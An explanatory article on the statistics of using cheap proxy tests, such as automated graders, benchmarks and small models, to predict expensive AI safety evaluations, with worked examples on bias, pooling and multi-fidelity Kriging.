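# When Cheap Proxy Evaluations Make Predictions of Expensive AI Safety Evaluations Worse

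## Cheap and expensive safety evaluations, and what it means for a proxy to do harm

AI safety evaluations test whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or measure how often it behaves in ways its developer wants to prevent. Some cost a few dollars and finish in minutes. Others need experts, volunteers, a laboratory or a lot of computing, and can take months. Testers therefore often run a cheap test, the *cheap proxy*, to help predict the result of an expensive, trusted one, the *target evaluation*.

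Since the late 1980s, engineers have used crude simulations to help predict the results of detailed ones. A wing designer, for example, may have enough computing time for only a handful of detailed airflow simulations but thousands of crude ones, and can use both to predict the detailed result for shapes tested only in the crude simulation. This often saves a lot of computing, but the crude results sometimes make the prediction less accurate than it would have been with the detailed runs alone. Few people have tested directly how often that happens in AI safety evaluation, so much of the evidence comes from engineering and statistical theory.

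### Three expensive tests and their cheap counterparts

Experts grade a transcript by reading the record of what a model wrote or did and deciding whether the model went wrong. The usual proxy is an *automated grader*, or judge, a program that scores the outputs instead and is normally another language model. Automated graders vary a good deal in price. PaperBench is a benchmark in which an AI agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, and grading it with OpenAI's small o3-mini model costs $66 a paper, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). With the larger o1, grading costs about $830 a paper, or $16,600 for all 20, which is twice the roughly $8,000 it costs to run the agent. So a tester may want to use a cheap grader to predict the scores of a more expensive one, even when no human grades the outputs.

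In a controlled trial with people, researchers give an AI model to a randomly chosen group of participants and compare their results with those of the other participants. One organiser describes such a trial in an account from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In it, 153 novices spent eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks in molecular biology, some with AI and some with only the internet. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for over a year. Four new frontier models came out while it ran. The proxy here is an automated benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that a program scores. Benchmarks can be expensive to build (METR puts two leading ones in biology at $0.4 million and $2.9 million), but rerunning one on a new model costs very little by comparison.

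A full test of the largest model is expensive mainly because of the computing. As of April 2026, one complete PaperBench evaluation of one agent cost about $9,500, and a single run of GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, could cost $2,829. Single runs are also noisy, so they may need repeating. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tested nine models on nine benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on one pass, and Hugging Face estimates that eight repeats would cost roughly $320,000. One way to save money is to test a smaller model, called a *small-model proxy*, in place of the large one. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, compared with $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Another way is to cut part of the test. OpenAI built a version of PaperBench that costs about $4,200 because it skips running the agent's code, but it doesn't check whether the code works.

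### Fidelity, surrogate models and paired results

*Fidelity* is how closely a source of results matches the quantity of interest. *Review of multi-fidelity models* (Fernández-Godino, Park and colleagues, 2016) defines a high-fidelity model as one that is accurate enough for the current task, and a low-fidelity model as a less accurate one that is typically cheaper. Fidelity therefore depends on the task. The laboratory trial is high-fidelity for the question of what novices could do with AI help over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It is lower-fidelity for the question of what a determined group could do after months of practice. METR notes that 40% of the participants never uploaded an image to the AI, though pictures of a failed experiment might have helped. Calling a test the target means only that testers have agreed to try to predict its result.

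Sometimes it is unclear which of two sources has the higher fidelity. Fernández-Godino and colleagues give the example of a one-dimensional simulation on a fine grid and a three-dimensional one on a coarse grid. A tester choosing between the full benchmark on a small model and a shortened benchmark on the largest model faces a similar problem.

A *surrogate model* is a statistical model fitted to the few results that somebody has paid for, which then predicts the results that nobody has measured. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose one for trials with people. Their quantity of interest is uplift, U, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it, and they would predict it from benchmark scores BM₁ to BMₙ:

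U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each β describes how much uplift changes when one benchmark score changes. Estimating the βs requires *paired results*, cases where both the proxy result and the target result are known. Here, those are older models with benchmark scores and a finished trial, and there are very few. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of past studies has nine uplift ratios from five studies, which used different tasks. Claude Opus 4 appears twice, with a ratio of 2.5 on one task and 1.82 on another, but a formula based only on its benchmark scores would predict the same ratio for both. Using a separate formula for each task would solve that problem but leave even fewer pairs for estimating each one.

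### Bias, variance and correlation

A prediction can miss for two reasons. *Bias* is systematic error: an automated grader that is too strict will be too strict tomorrow as well. The *proxy bias* is the average difference between the proxy result and the target result. *Variance* measures how much an estimate would scatter if one repeated the whole exercise with a fresh sample of transcripts. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use the standard decomposition of the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between an estimate and the truth:

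mean squared error = bias² + variance

If we treat an expert's verdicts as the truth, an expert who reads 50 randomly chosen transcripts gives an unbiased estimate with high variance. An automated grader that reads 10,000 gives an estimate with almost no variance, but grading more transcripts doesn't reduce any bias it has.

*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of results rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A constant offset doesn't affect it, so a grader that scores every answer 20 points higher than the expert does correlates perfectly with the expert, even though all its scores are wrong. Researchers may also recommend relying on a proxy when the correlation is low. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a minimum of 0.25 between uplift on a harmless practice task and uplift on the dangerous task it stands for. A straight line fitted to data with that correlation accounts for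 about 6% of the variation.

### Harm as a comparison

Whether a proxy does harm depends on what the tester would have predicted without it, so nobody can judge this by looking at the proxy alone. The *target-only baseline* is the best prediction that uses only the target results. *Negative transfer* occurs when adding the proxy gives a larger prediction error than that baseline.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of transcripts. If an expert grades 50 transcripts, the estimate from those grades alone, the target-only baseline, will typically be off by about 4.2 percentage points through chance. An automated grader that covers 10,000 transcripts and gives an estimate of 13% is off by only 3 points, so using it as a proxy improves the prediction. But if the expert grades 400 transcripts, the baseline's typical error falls to 1.5 points, and using the same proxy makes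 the prediction worse. Whether the proxy helps or harms depends on how its squared bias compares with the variance of the baseline.

A proxy can agree with the expert on nearly every transcript and still fail this comparison, because high agreement is easy to get when failures are rare. If a model misbehaves in 2% of transcripts, a grader that never flags anything agrees with the expert 98% of the time. But its estimate of the failure rate is zero, which is off by 2 percentage points, while an expert with 200 transcripts would typically be off by about 1.

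A proxy's effect also depends heavily on how the tester uses it. Berrada and colleagues used a language model as a helper to choose which test items should get a trusted label, then reweighted the labelled items to remove the bias from uneven selection. The helper's own answers never entered the estimate. Across four text-classification datasets, the method cut the median error by 32% compared with labelling items at random. A helper with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) worked well for evaluating a model with 70 billion. This use of a proxy is fairly low-risk, since a poor helper can add variance but not bias. The method still did poorly in one case, in which the 70-billion-parameter model served as the helper for its own evaluation. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to a large number of wrong labels in the dataset. Plausibly, the helper was confident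 on the mislabelled items and rarely selected them, so the few it did select had a large loss and a large weight.

### Four things one may want to predict

So far, the goal has been to estimate one model's failure rate. Any bias left in the proxy directly affects that estimate, as the 13% above did.

Bias in a grader does less harm when a tester only wants to know which of several models fails least. If the grader adds 10 percentage points to every model's failure rate, their order stays the same. But the order can change if the bias differs between models. If two models truly fail 4% and 6% of the time, and the grader adds 10 points to the first and 5 to the second, it reports 14% and 11%, which reverses their order. Cheap tests also have some of their best results in ranking. Hugging Face describes work on HELM, a large question-and-answer benchmark suite from Stanford, in which researchers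 cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same order of models. For benchmarks of agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, the comparable reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. These results don't show that the reduced tests measure any single model's failure rate accurately.

A developer may instead want results across many inputs or settings, such as the failure rate in each language or at each conversation length. The average bias can then mislead. For example, a grader that overstates the failure rate by 8 points on English transcripts and understates it by 8 points on Chinese ones will, with equal numbers of each, get the overall rate right and both languages wrong. If it overstated the rate by 8 points everywhere, the overall rate would be wrong, but the grader would still show correctly where the model fails more. Engineers who build surrogate models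 handle this by rescaling the proxy and then modelling the remaining difference from the target, called the *discrepancy*, as a function of the input.

Release decisions often depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold. A proxy gets this wrong when its bias moves the estimate across the threshold, which a small bias can do if the model is close to it and a large bias may not do if the model is far away. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a model that pushes a malicious user past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm, so a proxy that errs low is worse than one that errs high by the same amount.

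Some proxies can help show that a model is below a danger threshold, but not that it is above one. According to METR, developers could use biology benchmarks to help rule out danger while models scored below experts. This stopped working in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But the high scores did not establish danger either. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not significant.

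### Cheap tests as a first stage

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes this division of labour a rule for models that might enable severe harm. Before release, every covered model goes through "Scalable Evaluations", automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous capability. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance. An internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "Deep Dive", which may involve attacks by human experts, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, it can also conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. OpenAI said when it announced this version of the framework that automated tests can keep up with more frequent releases.

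This arrangement is looser than what engineers mean by combining two simulations. Fernández-Godino and colleagues exclude from their survey any method that merely replaces the expensive model with the cheap one, even if it occasionally checks the cheap model's accuracy, because such methods gain speed by giving up accuracy. A staged procedure also affects which models get both a proxy score and a deep-dive result. If deep dives mostly follow high scores, the developer will find out about false alarms but learn much less about models that scored low and were dangerous anyway. This gap is not inevitable, because the Safety Advisory Group has discretion to investigate further, but the procedure does not close it automatically.

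OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document, acknowledges that some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a pass does not establish that it has. It adds that OpenAI has treated models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule this out. OpenAI followed this approach with a model called Astra. On August 7, 2026, it determined that Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities and tightened its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported this and announced that the company would revise the Preparedness Framework. On September 1, after additional evaluations, the company concluded in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. This kind of caution protects against a proxy that gives an unclear result, but does little when a proxy clearly and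 wrongly indicates that a model is below the threshold.

Outside OpenAI, METR and Vaccaro and colleagues have proposed similar arrangements, and both would produce some paired results regardless of the proxy score. Vaccaro and colleagues would forecast uplift from benchmarks and keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast exceeds a set threshold. METR suggests running trials about twice a year to validate the benchmarks, which would be used to evaluate each new model in between. It restricts this approach to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model whose weights it has not released. If a developer cannot reverse a release, a trial six months later would reveal the proxy's error too late.

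## How much bias a prediction can tolerate

A short calculation gives the number of expert labels above which a biased grader makes a prediction worse. Most of the theory comes from medicine and social policy, where researchers have a little trusted data from randomised trials and a lot of less trustworthy observational data, such as the records of patients whose treatment was not assigned at random. The algebra is the same when the trusted data are expert labels and the less trustworthy data are automated grades.

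### The break-even condition

Suppose experts label n transcripts as safe or unsafe, and a single label has variance s². The average of these labels is the target-only baseline. It has no bias, so its mean squared error is just its variance:

A = s²/n

A proxy labels N other transcripts. Its average is off by the proxy bias b and also has some sampling variance, v/N, where v is the variance of a single proxy label. Its mean squared error is

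B = b² + v/N

A tester can combine the two averages by giving the proxy a weight w and the experts the remaining 1 − w. If the samples are independent, the mean squared error of the combination is

MSE(w) = (1 − w)²A + w²B

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

w* = A/(A + B)

At that weight the error is AB/(A + B), which is smaller than both A and B. Chen, Owen and Shi derive these formulas in *Data enriched linear regression* (2013) for a problem at Google, which had a small panel of consumers chosen by random sampling and a potentially much larger panel of volunteers. Zhang, Ham and Jasin point out in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026) that if a tester knows the bias and both variances, even a badly biased source reduces the error, because the best weight for that source gets very small but never reaches zero.

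The proxy makes the prediction worse when it gets too much weight. The combination beats the baseline when (1 − w)²A + w²B is less than A, which simplifies to w < 2A/(A + B). This limit is twice the best weight, and any weight above it does harm. If the proxy alone is more accurate than the experts' average, the limit is above 1, so no weight between 0 and 1 can do harm.

Testers often fix the weight without considering b at all. Reporting the proxy's rate instead of the experts' rate sets w to 1, which helps only if B is less than A. Pooling, which means putting all the labels in one pile and averaging them, sets w to N/(n + N). If expert and proxy labels have equal variance, pooling helps only when

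b² < s²(1/n + 1/N)

With thousands of proxy labels, 1/N hardly matters, and both practices require roughly that the bias be smaller than s/√n. This is the *standard error* of the target-only baseline, the typical size of its error due to chance.

### A grader that is worth 33 human labels

As a made-up example, take a model whose true unsafe rate is 10%, and a grader that catches 80% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 8% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are unsafe. The grader flags 80 of those, plus 72 of the 900 safe ones, and reports a rate of 15.2%. The bias b is therefore 5.2 points. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the general formula, which here amounts to

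b = (false alarm rate × safe share) − (miss rate × unsafe share) = 7.2 − 2.0 = 5.2 points

A yes-or-no label with a 10% rate has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With plenty of grader labels, the break-even number of human labels is s²/b² = 0.09/0.0027, or about 33. The grader's rate is the better estimate until the number of human labels passes that point, after which the human labels alone are better. The table shows typical errors (the square root of the mean squared error) when the grader has labelled 10,000 outputs.

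| Human labels | Error of human labels alone | Error of grader alone | Best weight on grader | Error at best weight | Weight above which the grader does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | 5.2 points | 0.62 | 4.1 points | none |
| 50 | 4.2 points | 5.2 points | 0.40 | 3.3 points | 0.80 |
| 400 | 1.5 points | 5.2 points | 0.08 | 1.4 points | 0.15 |

Replacing 50 human labels with the grader's rate makes the prediction worse, although giving that rate a weight of 0.4 would have improved it. With 400 labels, even a plain average of the human and grader rates would raise the error from 1.5 points to 2.7.

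Running the grader on more outputs barely changes any of this. Its typical error is 5.3 points with 1,000 labels, 5.21 with 10,000 and 5.20 with a million. According to Chen, Owen and Shi, even an unlimited supply of biased data, given the best weight, is worth at most s²/b² extra observations from the trusted source, which is again 33 here. An extra 33 human labels would be a big improvement if we had only 20, but would hardly matter if we had 400.

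The break-even point rises quickly as the bias shrinks. Halving the bias to 2.6 points would raise it to 133 labels, and a bias of 1 point would raise it to 900. It also depends on how common failures are, which is a problem for safety work, where failures are often rare. If the model's true unsafe rate were 1%, the same grader would report 8.7%, because nearly all its flags would be false alarms. An estimate from just two human labels would then have a smaller mean squared error than the grader's, because both labels would almost always be "safe", giving an estimate of 0%, which is only 1 point off.

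### Estimating the bias from the same scarce labels

All these calculations use b, which a real tester doesn't know. The obvious estimate is the difference between the grader's average and the human average. If the samples are independent, this difference has variance A + v/N, which is never less than A. Estimating the bias is therefore at least as hard as estimating the quantity the tester wanted, as Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) observe in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*. With 50 human labels, the estimate of the 5.2-point bias has a standard error of 4.3 points, so it could easily come out at 1 or 9.

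Subtracting the estimated bias from the grader's rate doesn't solve this problem, because the result is just the human average, as Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021) point out in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*. If the grader's rate is 15.2% and the human rate is 12%, the estimated bias is 3.2 points, and subtracting it from 15.2% gives 12%. Corrected estimators can improve on the human average when people and the grader judge the same transcripts, because they use the correlation between the two sets of verdicts.

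If a tester knew from another source that the grader always added 5.2 points, the tester could subtract them, leaving only sampling variance. The 10,000 grader labels would then be about as informative as 7,000 human labels.

The bias depends on the model as well as on the grader. The grader in the example overstates the unsafe rate by 7.4 points for a model that is unsafe 2% of the time, and understates it by 3.2 points for one that is unsafe 40% of the time. It still ranks the models correctly as long as its two error rates are the same for every model. But suppose a second model is unsafe 12% of the time and its failures are subtler, so the grader catches only 60% of them and wrongly flags 5% of its safe outputs. The grader then reports an unsafe rate of 11.6%, which makes the second model look safer than the first.

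Dorner and colleagues prove that a ranking can reverse completely. In their example, a judge model's answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key for models that get right everything the judge does, and more. Whenever one of these models correctly answers a question the judge got wrong, it is marked wrong, so the best model comes last. They also calculate how large the bias can be at a given rate of agreement with the truth. The grader in the running example agrees with the truth on 90.8% of outputs. A grader with the same agreement could overstate the rate it measures by 9.2 points if all its errors were false alarms, or understate it by 9.2 points if they were all misses.

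If a bias varies across inputs, a correction measured on one test set can be wrong for another. Suppose the 8% false alarm rate is an average of 4% on ordinary chat and 20% on computer security questions, in a test set that is three-quarters chat. If the next test set is half chat and half security questions, the false alarm rate rises to 12% and the bias to 8.8 points, even if the model and the grader stay the same. A tester who subtracts the old 5.2 points is still off by 3.6 points.

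### What statisticians have proved about pooling

A tester who can defend an upper bound on the size of the bias can pool the two sources if the bound is below the standard error of the trusted estimate, and otherwise ignore the biased source. This is close to the break-even condition derived above. Chen, Zhang and Ye show that this simple rule's worst-case error is within a constant factor of the lowest any method can achieve. Their proof that no method improves on it by more than a constant factor assumes a particular model with normally distributed outcomes. The result also describes only how fast the error shrinks as samples grow, so a method that is optimal in this sense can still be a good deal worse than another at 50 labels.

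Without such a bound, no rule is safe at every level of bias. Oberst and colleagues trace this to Charles Stein's 1956 result that no method of estimating a single mean from normally distributed data has a smaller mean squared error than the sample average for every value of the true mean. A rule that reduces error when the bias is small must therefore increase it at some other level of bias. The increase is largest in a middle range, where the bias is large enough to matter but too small to detect reliably. In their simulation with two equally precise sources, a *plug-in* rule, which puts the estimated bias into the formula for the best weight, reduced error until the bias reached about two standard errors. Most of the rules they compared did worst when the bias was between three and five standard errors.

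If the sources are independent and their variances are known, the plug-in rule's mean squared error is at most 2.25 times the baseline's, however large the bias, whereas simple pooling has no such limit. With 50 human labels in the running example, the plug-in rule's typical error is therefore at most about 6.4 points.

Chen, Owen and Shi compared several rules in a simulation with 100 trusted observations and 1,000 possibly biased ones. The plug-in rule had the best worst-case performance. The poorest came from the familiar procedure of testing whether the two averages differ significantly and pooling the data if they don't. That procedure recovered quickly once the bias was large enough to be obvious, but it didn't get the full benefit of pooling when there was no bias.

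Another option is to choose the weight by cross-validation on the trusted data. *Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) holds out part of the trial data, combines the rest with the observational data at various weights, and picks the weight that best predicts the held-out part. In the paper's simulations, compared with using the trial alone, this lowered the mean squared error by 10% to 35% when the bias was about 0.8 standard errors, made no difference at about 1.2, and multiplied the error by 1.2 to 1.8 at about 2. In the running example, the bias is 0.8 standard errors with 20 human labels, 1.2 with 50 and 2 with about 130. If graders behave like the simulated data, cross-validation would help with 20 labels, make no difference with 50 and do harm with 130. The ideal weight would help in all three cases, but calculating it requires knowing b.

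Yang and colleagues also tried their method on semi-synthetic data modelled on a job-training trial with 445 participants, whose observational comparison groups are known to be biased. The trial alone estimated the effect on earnings with a typical error of about $650. Adding observational data by cross-validation increased the error in five of six configurations, by up to 19%. Using the observational data alone gave errors between roughly $800 and $17,000, so cross-validation avoided most of the possible damage. Yang and colleagues prove that their method beats both sources if the bias is small enough, but the guarantee requires the two averages to be about equally precise, so it isn't useful for combining 50 human labels with 10,000 automated ones.

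Confidence intervals are harder still. A tester may want to state with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below some threshold. Chen, Zhang and Ye prove that no amount of observational data can shorten the trial-only interval by more than a constant factor if the interval must stay valid for every plausible bias, unless the tester has strong reason to think the bias is small. With a defensible bound on the bias, the tester can pool the trial and observational data, then widen the interval by that bound on each side.

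With several proxies, positive and negative biases may partly cancel. Zhang and colleagues find that more varied biases give the weights more room to cancel them, but also more room to overfit to noisy estimates of those biases. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) extends the case for pooling to many biased estimates whose errors average out as the number of estimates grows. That is a strong assumption for a panel of automated graders, since similar language models may well make the same mistakes.

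Stein's obstacle also weakens when a tester estimates several quantities at once, such as the failure rate in each of ten languages. Chen, Owen and Shi prove that, in a regression with at least five coefficients, normally distributed errors and enough trusted data, a suitable weighting of the trusted and biased data always has a lower total error than using the trusted data alone, no matter how large the bias. The gain becomes tiny when the bias is large. The guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate for any one language may get worse.

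Obst, Ghattas and colleagues (2021) show in *Transfer Learning for Linear Regression* that the same source data can improve some predictions and damage others. They fit a linear model to plentiful source data, then adjust it with a few steps of training on scarce target data. For any new input, they derive an exact formula for how much this improves on a model fitted to the target data alone. The gain is the variance saved minus the noise and squared bias that the source adds. With a single coefficient, the formula reduces to the break-even condition for two averages, but with more coefficients the gain depends on the input. Putting estimates into the formula worked poorly in their experiments. They offer a statistical test instead, but the user must supply an upper limit on how far apart the source and target models are.

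## Combining two sources in one surrogate model, and how it fails

Suppose a tester wants a model's failure rate at every conversation length from 1 to 40 turns, rather than one overall rate, but experts have graded only conversations of 5, 10, 20 and 40 turns. A surrogate model can estimate the rates at the other lengths. Adding an automated grader's scores for every length can make those estimates better or worse.

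All the experiments in this section use engineering simulations or artificial test functions, so their numbers may not apply directly to AI safety evaluations. Most of these simulations give the same result every time, whereas a safety test gives a somewhat different failure rate on each new batch of transcripts.

### Kriging

Kriging, also called Gaussian process regression, predicts the result at an untested input from the results at nearby ones. D. G. Krige, a South African mining engineer, pioneered it in the 1950s to estimate ore grades from core samples. As Giacomini and Díez (2026) explain in *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems*, the method treats the value at every input as a random variable with a normal distribution. The closer two inputs are, the more strongly their values are correlated:

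correlation(x, x′) = exp(−θ|x − x′|^p)

Here θ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance, and p sets how smooth the curve is. The software chooses the values of θ and p that make the measured results most probable. The prediction is the overall mean plus a weighted sum of correlations with the measured points. Far from any measured point, the prediction returns to the mean and its stated uncertainty grows.

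The method needs a way to measure distance between inputs. Conversation length and training compute have an obvious one, but prompt types such as "medical advice" and "computer security" don't. *Multi-Fidelity Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization* (Zanjani Foumani, Shishehbor and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of Kriging that places each category on a map, so that categories with similar results lie close together. It has to learn the map from the data, which leaves less information for estimating the rest of the model.

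Basic Kriging also passes exactly through every measured result. That suits a simulation without noise, but an expert estimate based on a few dozen transcripts is noisy, and a curve that passes through it reproduces its error. For noisy results, *Uncertainty-aware multi-fidelity surrogate modeling with noisy data* (Giannoukou, Marelli and Sudret, 2024) instead fits a smooth curve that passes near the points.

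### The Kennedy-O'Hagan model step by step

Engineers call the version with two sources *co-Kriging*. Much of this work follows a model that the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published in 2000:

target(x) = ρ × proxy(x) + discrepancy(x)

The number ρ rescales the proxy, and the discrepancy is whatever remains. The table gives three ways to read the equation in a safety evaluation.

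| x | Target | Proxy | What the discrepancy has to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt type or conversation length | Failure rate according to experts | Failure rate according to an automated grader | The grader is stricter on some inputs than on others |
| Model | Uplift in a trial with people | Benchmark score | Some models are harder for novices to use than their scores suggest |
| Training setting, such as the share of safety examples | Failure rate of a large model | Failure rate of a small model trained the same way | The setting affects large and small models differently |

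For example, the grader from the previous section catches 80% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 8% of safe ones, so its reported rate, in percentage points, is 8 + 0.72 × the true rate. The true rate is therefore 1.39 × the reported rate − 11.1. If the experts' rates are accurate, the fitting goes as follows.

1. The tester runs the grader on conversations of many lengths and fits a Kriging curve to the rates it reports. If the grader costs almost nothing, the tester can run it at every length and use its results directly.
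2. At the four lengths that experts have also graded, the tester compares the two sets of rates and estimates ρ. Here it is 1.39.
3. The tester multiplies the grader's rates at those four lengths by ρ, subtracts them from the experts' rates, and fits a second Kriging curve to what is left. Here that is −11.1 points at every length.
4. For a length that no expert has graded, the tester multiplies the grader's rate by ρ and adds the discrepancy. If the grader reports 22.4% at 30 turns, the prediction is 1.39 × 22.4 − 11.1, or 20%.

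The grader's bias, which ranged from +7.4 to −3.2 points in the previous section, has disappeared. This is because the grader's two error rates are the same at every length, so the discrepancy is a constant, which is the easiest curve to learn.

Forrester, Sóbester and Keane (2007), in *Multi-fidelity optimization via surrogate modelling*, show how much this can help with a one-variable test function. They ran the high-fidelity function at only four points, where it is about 3.0, 0.1, −0.1 and 15.8. The curve dips to −6 between the third and fourth points, which can't be inferred from those values, and Kriging on the four points gave a poor approximation. Their low-fidelity function was half the high-fidelity one plus a straight line. Adding 11 low-fidelity points brought the combined prediction very close to the true curve. The estimate of ρ was 1.87 (the true value is 2), and the discrepancy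 curve made up for most of the difference.

Forrester and colleagues estimate ρ together with the discrepancy, by trying many values and keeping the one that makes the leftover differences most probable. They warn that the estimate can be misleading when there are few target results. Giannoukou and colleagues use a simpler estimate, the average ratio of the target result to the proxy result. In the grader example, the ratios at true rates of 10% and 20% are 0.66 and 0.89, so this method would give a ρ of about 0.78 instead of 1.39. The discrepancy would then range from about −2 points to almost +3, so the second curve would have to fit more variation.

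The ratio fails badly when proxy values are close to zero, as failure rates often are in safety work. If experts find failures in 2% of transcripts and the grader finds them in 0.1%, the ratio for that pair is 20, which can outweigh the others. For such cases, Giannoukou and colleagues suggest dividing the standard deviation of the target results by that of the proxy results, but they caution that this estimate is sensitive to noise.

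The model also assumes that the target results are correct and that all the inaccuracy comes from the proxy. If the experts all miss the same kind of problem, the combined prediction will miss it too.

### How the proxy can make the prediction worse

If ρ is zero, the proxy drops out of the equation, leaving only a Kriging model of the target results. Combining the sources would therefore be fairly safe if fitting always set ρ close to zero for a useless proxy. Toal (2015), in *Some Considerations Regarding the Use of Multi-fidelity Kriging*, found that it often doesn't. For three of four test functions, ρ could stay large even when the proxy was almost uncorrelated with the target. For two of those three, ρ also varied widely between sets of sample points.

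When the proxy is poor and ρ is large, the discrepancy has to cancel the proxy's errors. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on every prompt type, but the grader's false alarm rate jumps between 2% and 20% from one type to another. A few expert results would be enough to predict the flat 10%, but the combined model has to learn all the jumps in order to cancel them. Forrester et al. and Giannoukou et al. both state that, to avoid this, the discrepancy must be simpler to model than the target.

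A single ρ may also not suit every kind of input. In the previous section, the grader wrongly flagged 4% of safe ordinary chat and 20% of safe answers to security questions. If it catches 80% of unsafe outputs in both groups, the correct ρ is 1.32 for chat and 1.67 for security. *Deep Gaussian Processes for Multi-fidelity Modeling* (Cutajar, Pullin and colleagues, 2019) describes models that let the relationship change with x. However, Giannoukou and colleagues cite a comparison in which nonlinear methods could beat linear ones when the two sources were weakly correlated, but needed more high-fidelity data to do so.

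Even the linear model has few target results for the number of settings it estimates. In Toal's two-variable problems, a target-only model estimates a θ and a p for each variable, four settings in all, from 10 target results. The combined model estimates four such settings for the discrepancy, plus ρ, from 8 target results. Forrester and colleagues' rule of thumb is 10 points per input variable, or somewhat fewer from the target if the two sources have a simple relationship. Vaccaro and colleagues collected nine uplift ratios from past trials, one fewer than the 10 suggested for a single input variable.

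The combined model can also fail where target data is missing. Far from the points experts have graded, the discrepancy curve returns to its average, so the prediction takes its shape from the proxy. Suppose the grader wrongly flags long conversations more often than short ones, and experts have graded nothing longer than 20 turns. The combined model will then predict that failures keep rising after 20 turns, even if they don't. A target-only model might also be wrong there, but it wouldn't reproduce the grader's false trend.

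### Toal's Branin experiment

To test how good a proxy has to be, Toal varied its quality while keeping the budget fixed. The target function was the Branin function, a standard two-variable test formula with a squared term, a cosine term and a constant. To make the proxy, Toal subtracted A + 0.5 times the squared term from the target function, with A running from 0 to 1.

At A = 0, half the squared term is left, and the squared correlation between the two functions, r², is 0.985. Near A = 0.5, the term vanishes and r² falls almost to zero. As A increases beyond that, the term returns with the opposite sign. The cheap function's values then move further from the costly function's, but r² rises again because the two functions are nearly mirror images in shape.

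The target-only model had 10 target points. The combined model had 8 target points and used the rest of the budget for 8, 14, 20 or 30 proxy points, depending on whether Toal assumed that one target point used as much of the budget as 4, 7, 10 or 15 proxy points. Toal measured the errors at 1,000 separate test points and averaged the results over 50 random sampling plans.

With 8 proxy points and 8 target points, the r² between the combined model's predictions and the true values was in most cases half that of the target-only model. This was mainly because 8 points were too few to fit the proxy surface. Even at A = 0, where the proxy was excellent, the surface fitted to 8 proxy points had an r² of only 0.296 with the proxy function itself, compared with 0.996 for 30 points. A tester with an automated grader can usually collect enough proxy results to avoid this problem, but one whose proxy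 is a series of small training runs may not be able to.

With more proxy points, the combined model could be more accurate than the target-only one, but only where r² between the proxy and target functions was above about 0.6 (a correlation above about 0.77, or below about −0.77 for a reversed proxy). The size of the proxy's error mattered much less. At A = 1 the gap between the two functions was three times as large as at A = 0, yet the combined model was considerably more accurate than the target-only one. A negative ρ can correct for a reversed proxy, so a grader that reliably gave its best scores to the worst answers would be very useful.

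Adding target points improved both models but didn't make up for a poor proxy. When Toal varied the number of target points and kept 30 proxy points, the Branin threshold was higher, at an r² of about 0.8. Below that threshold, the target-only model with the same total budget still performed better, regardless of the number of target points. The corresponding thresholds for three other test functions, with two, three and ten variables, were about 0.5, 0.53 and 0.72.

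A proxy that isn't much cheaper to run than the target must correlate with it even more closely. On the Branin test function, when a proxy point used half as much of the budget as a target point, the combined model needed an r² of about 0.95 to outperform a model built from target points alone, and then only with 3 target points and 14 proxy points. Toal generally advises requiring an r² above 0.9, but a tester with few paired results can only estimate r² roughly.

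All these comparisons test whether part of a budget should go to the proxy. If a tester already has the grader's results for free, the combined model only has to beat a model fitted to 8 expensive points, not 10. Losing to the 10-point model doesn't prove that adding the grader's results made the 8-point model worse.

### When more cheap data makes things worse

Some of Toal's other results hold the number of expensive points fixed, so they come closer to showing that the cheap data themselves do damage. One test used the Paciorek function, another two-variable formula, with a cheap version almost uncorrelated with it. Raising the number of cheap points from 8 to 30 improved the proxy surface, whose r² with the cheap function rose from 0.289 to 0.754, but made the combined prediction worse. The same thing happened with the three-variable Hartmann function when the number of cheap points rose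 from 12 to 60.

Results on real engineering problems range from large gains to large losses. In one problem, a detailed simulation of a jet engine took about six days and a simplified one took a thirtieth of that time. The r² between their results was 0.972. When Toal replaced one of five detailed runs with 30 simplified ones, the error fell in all three repeats.

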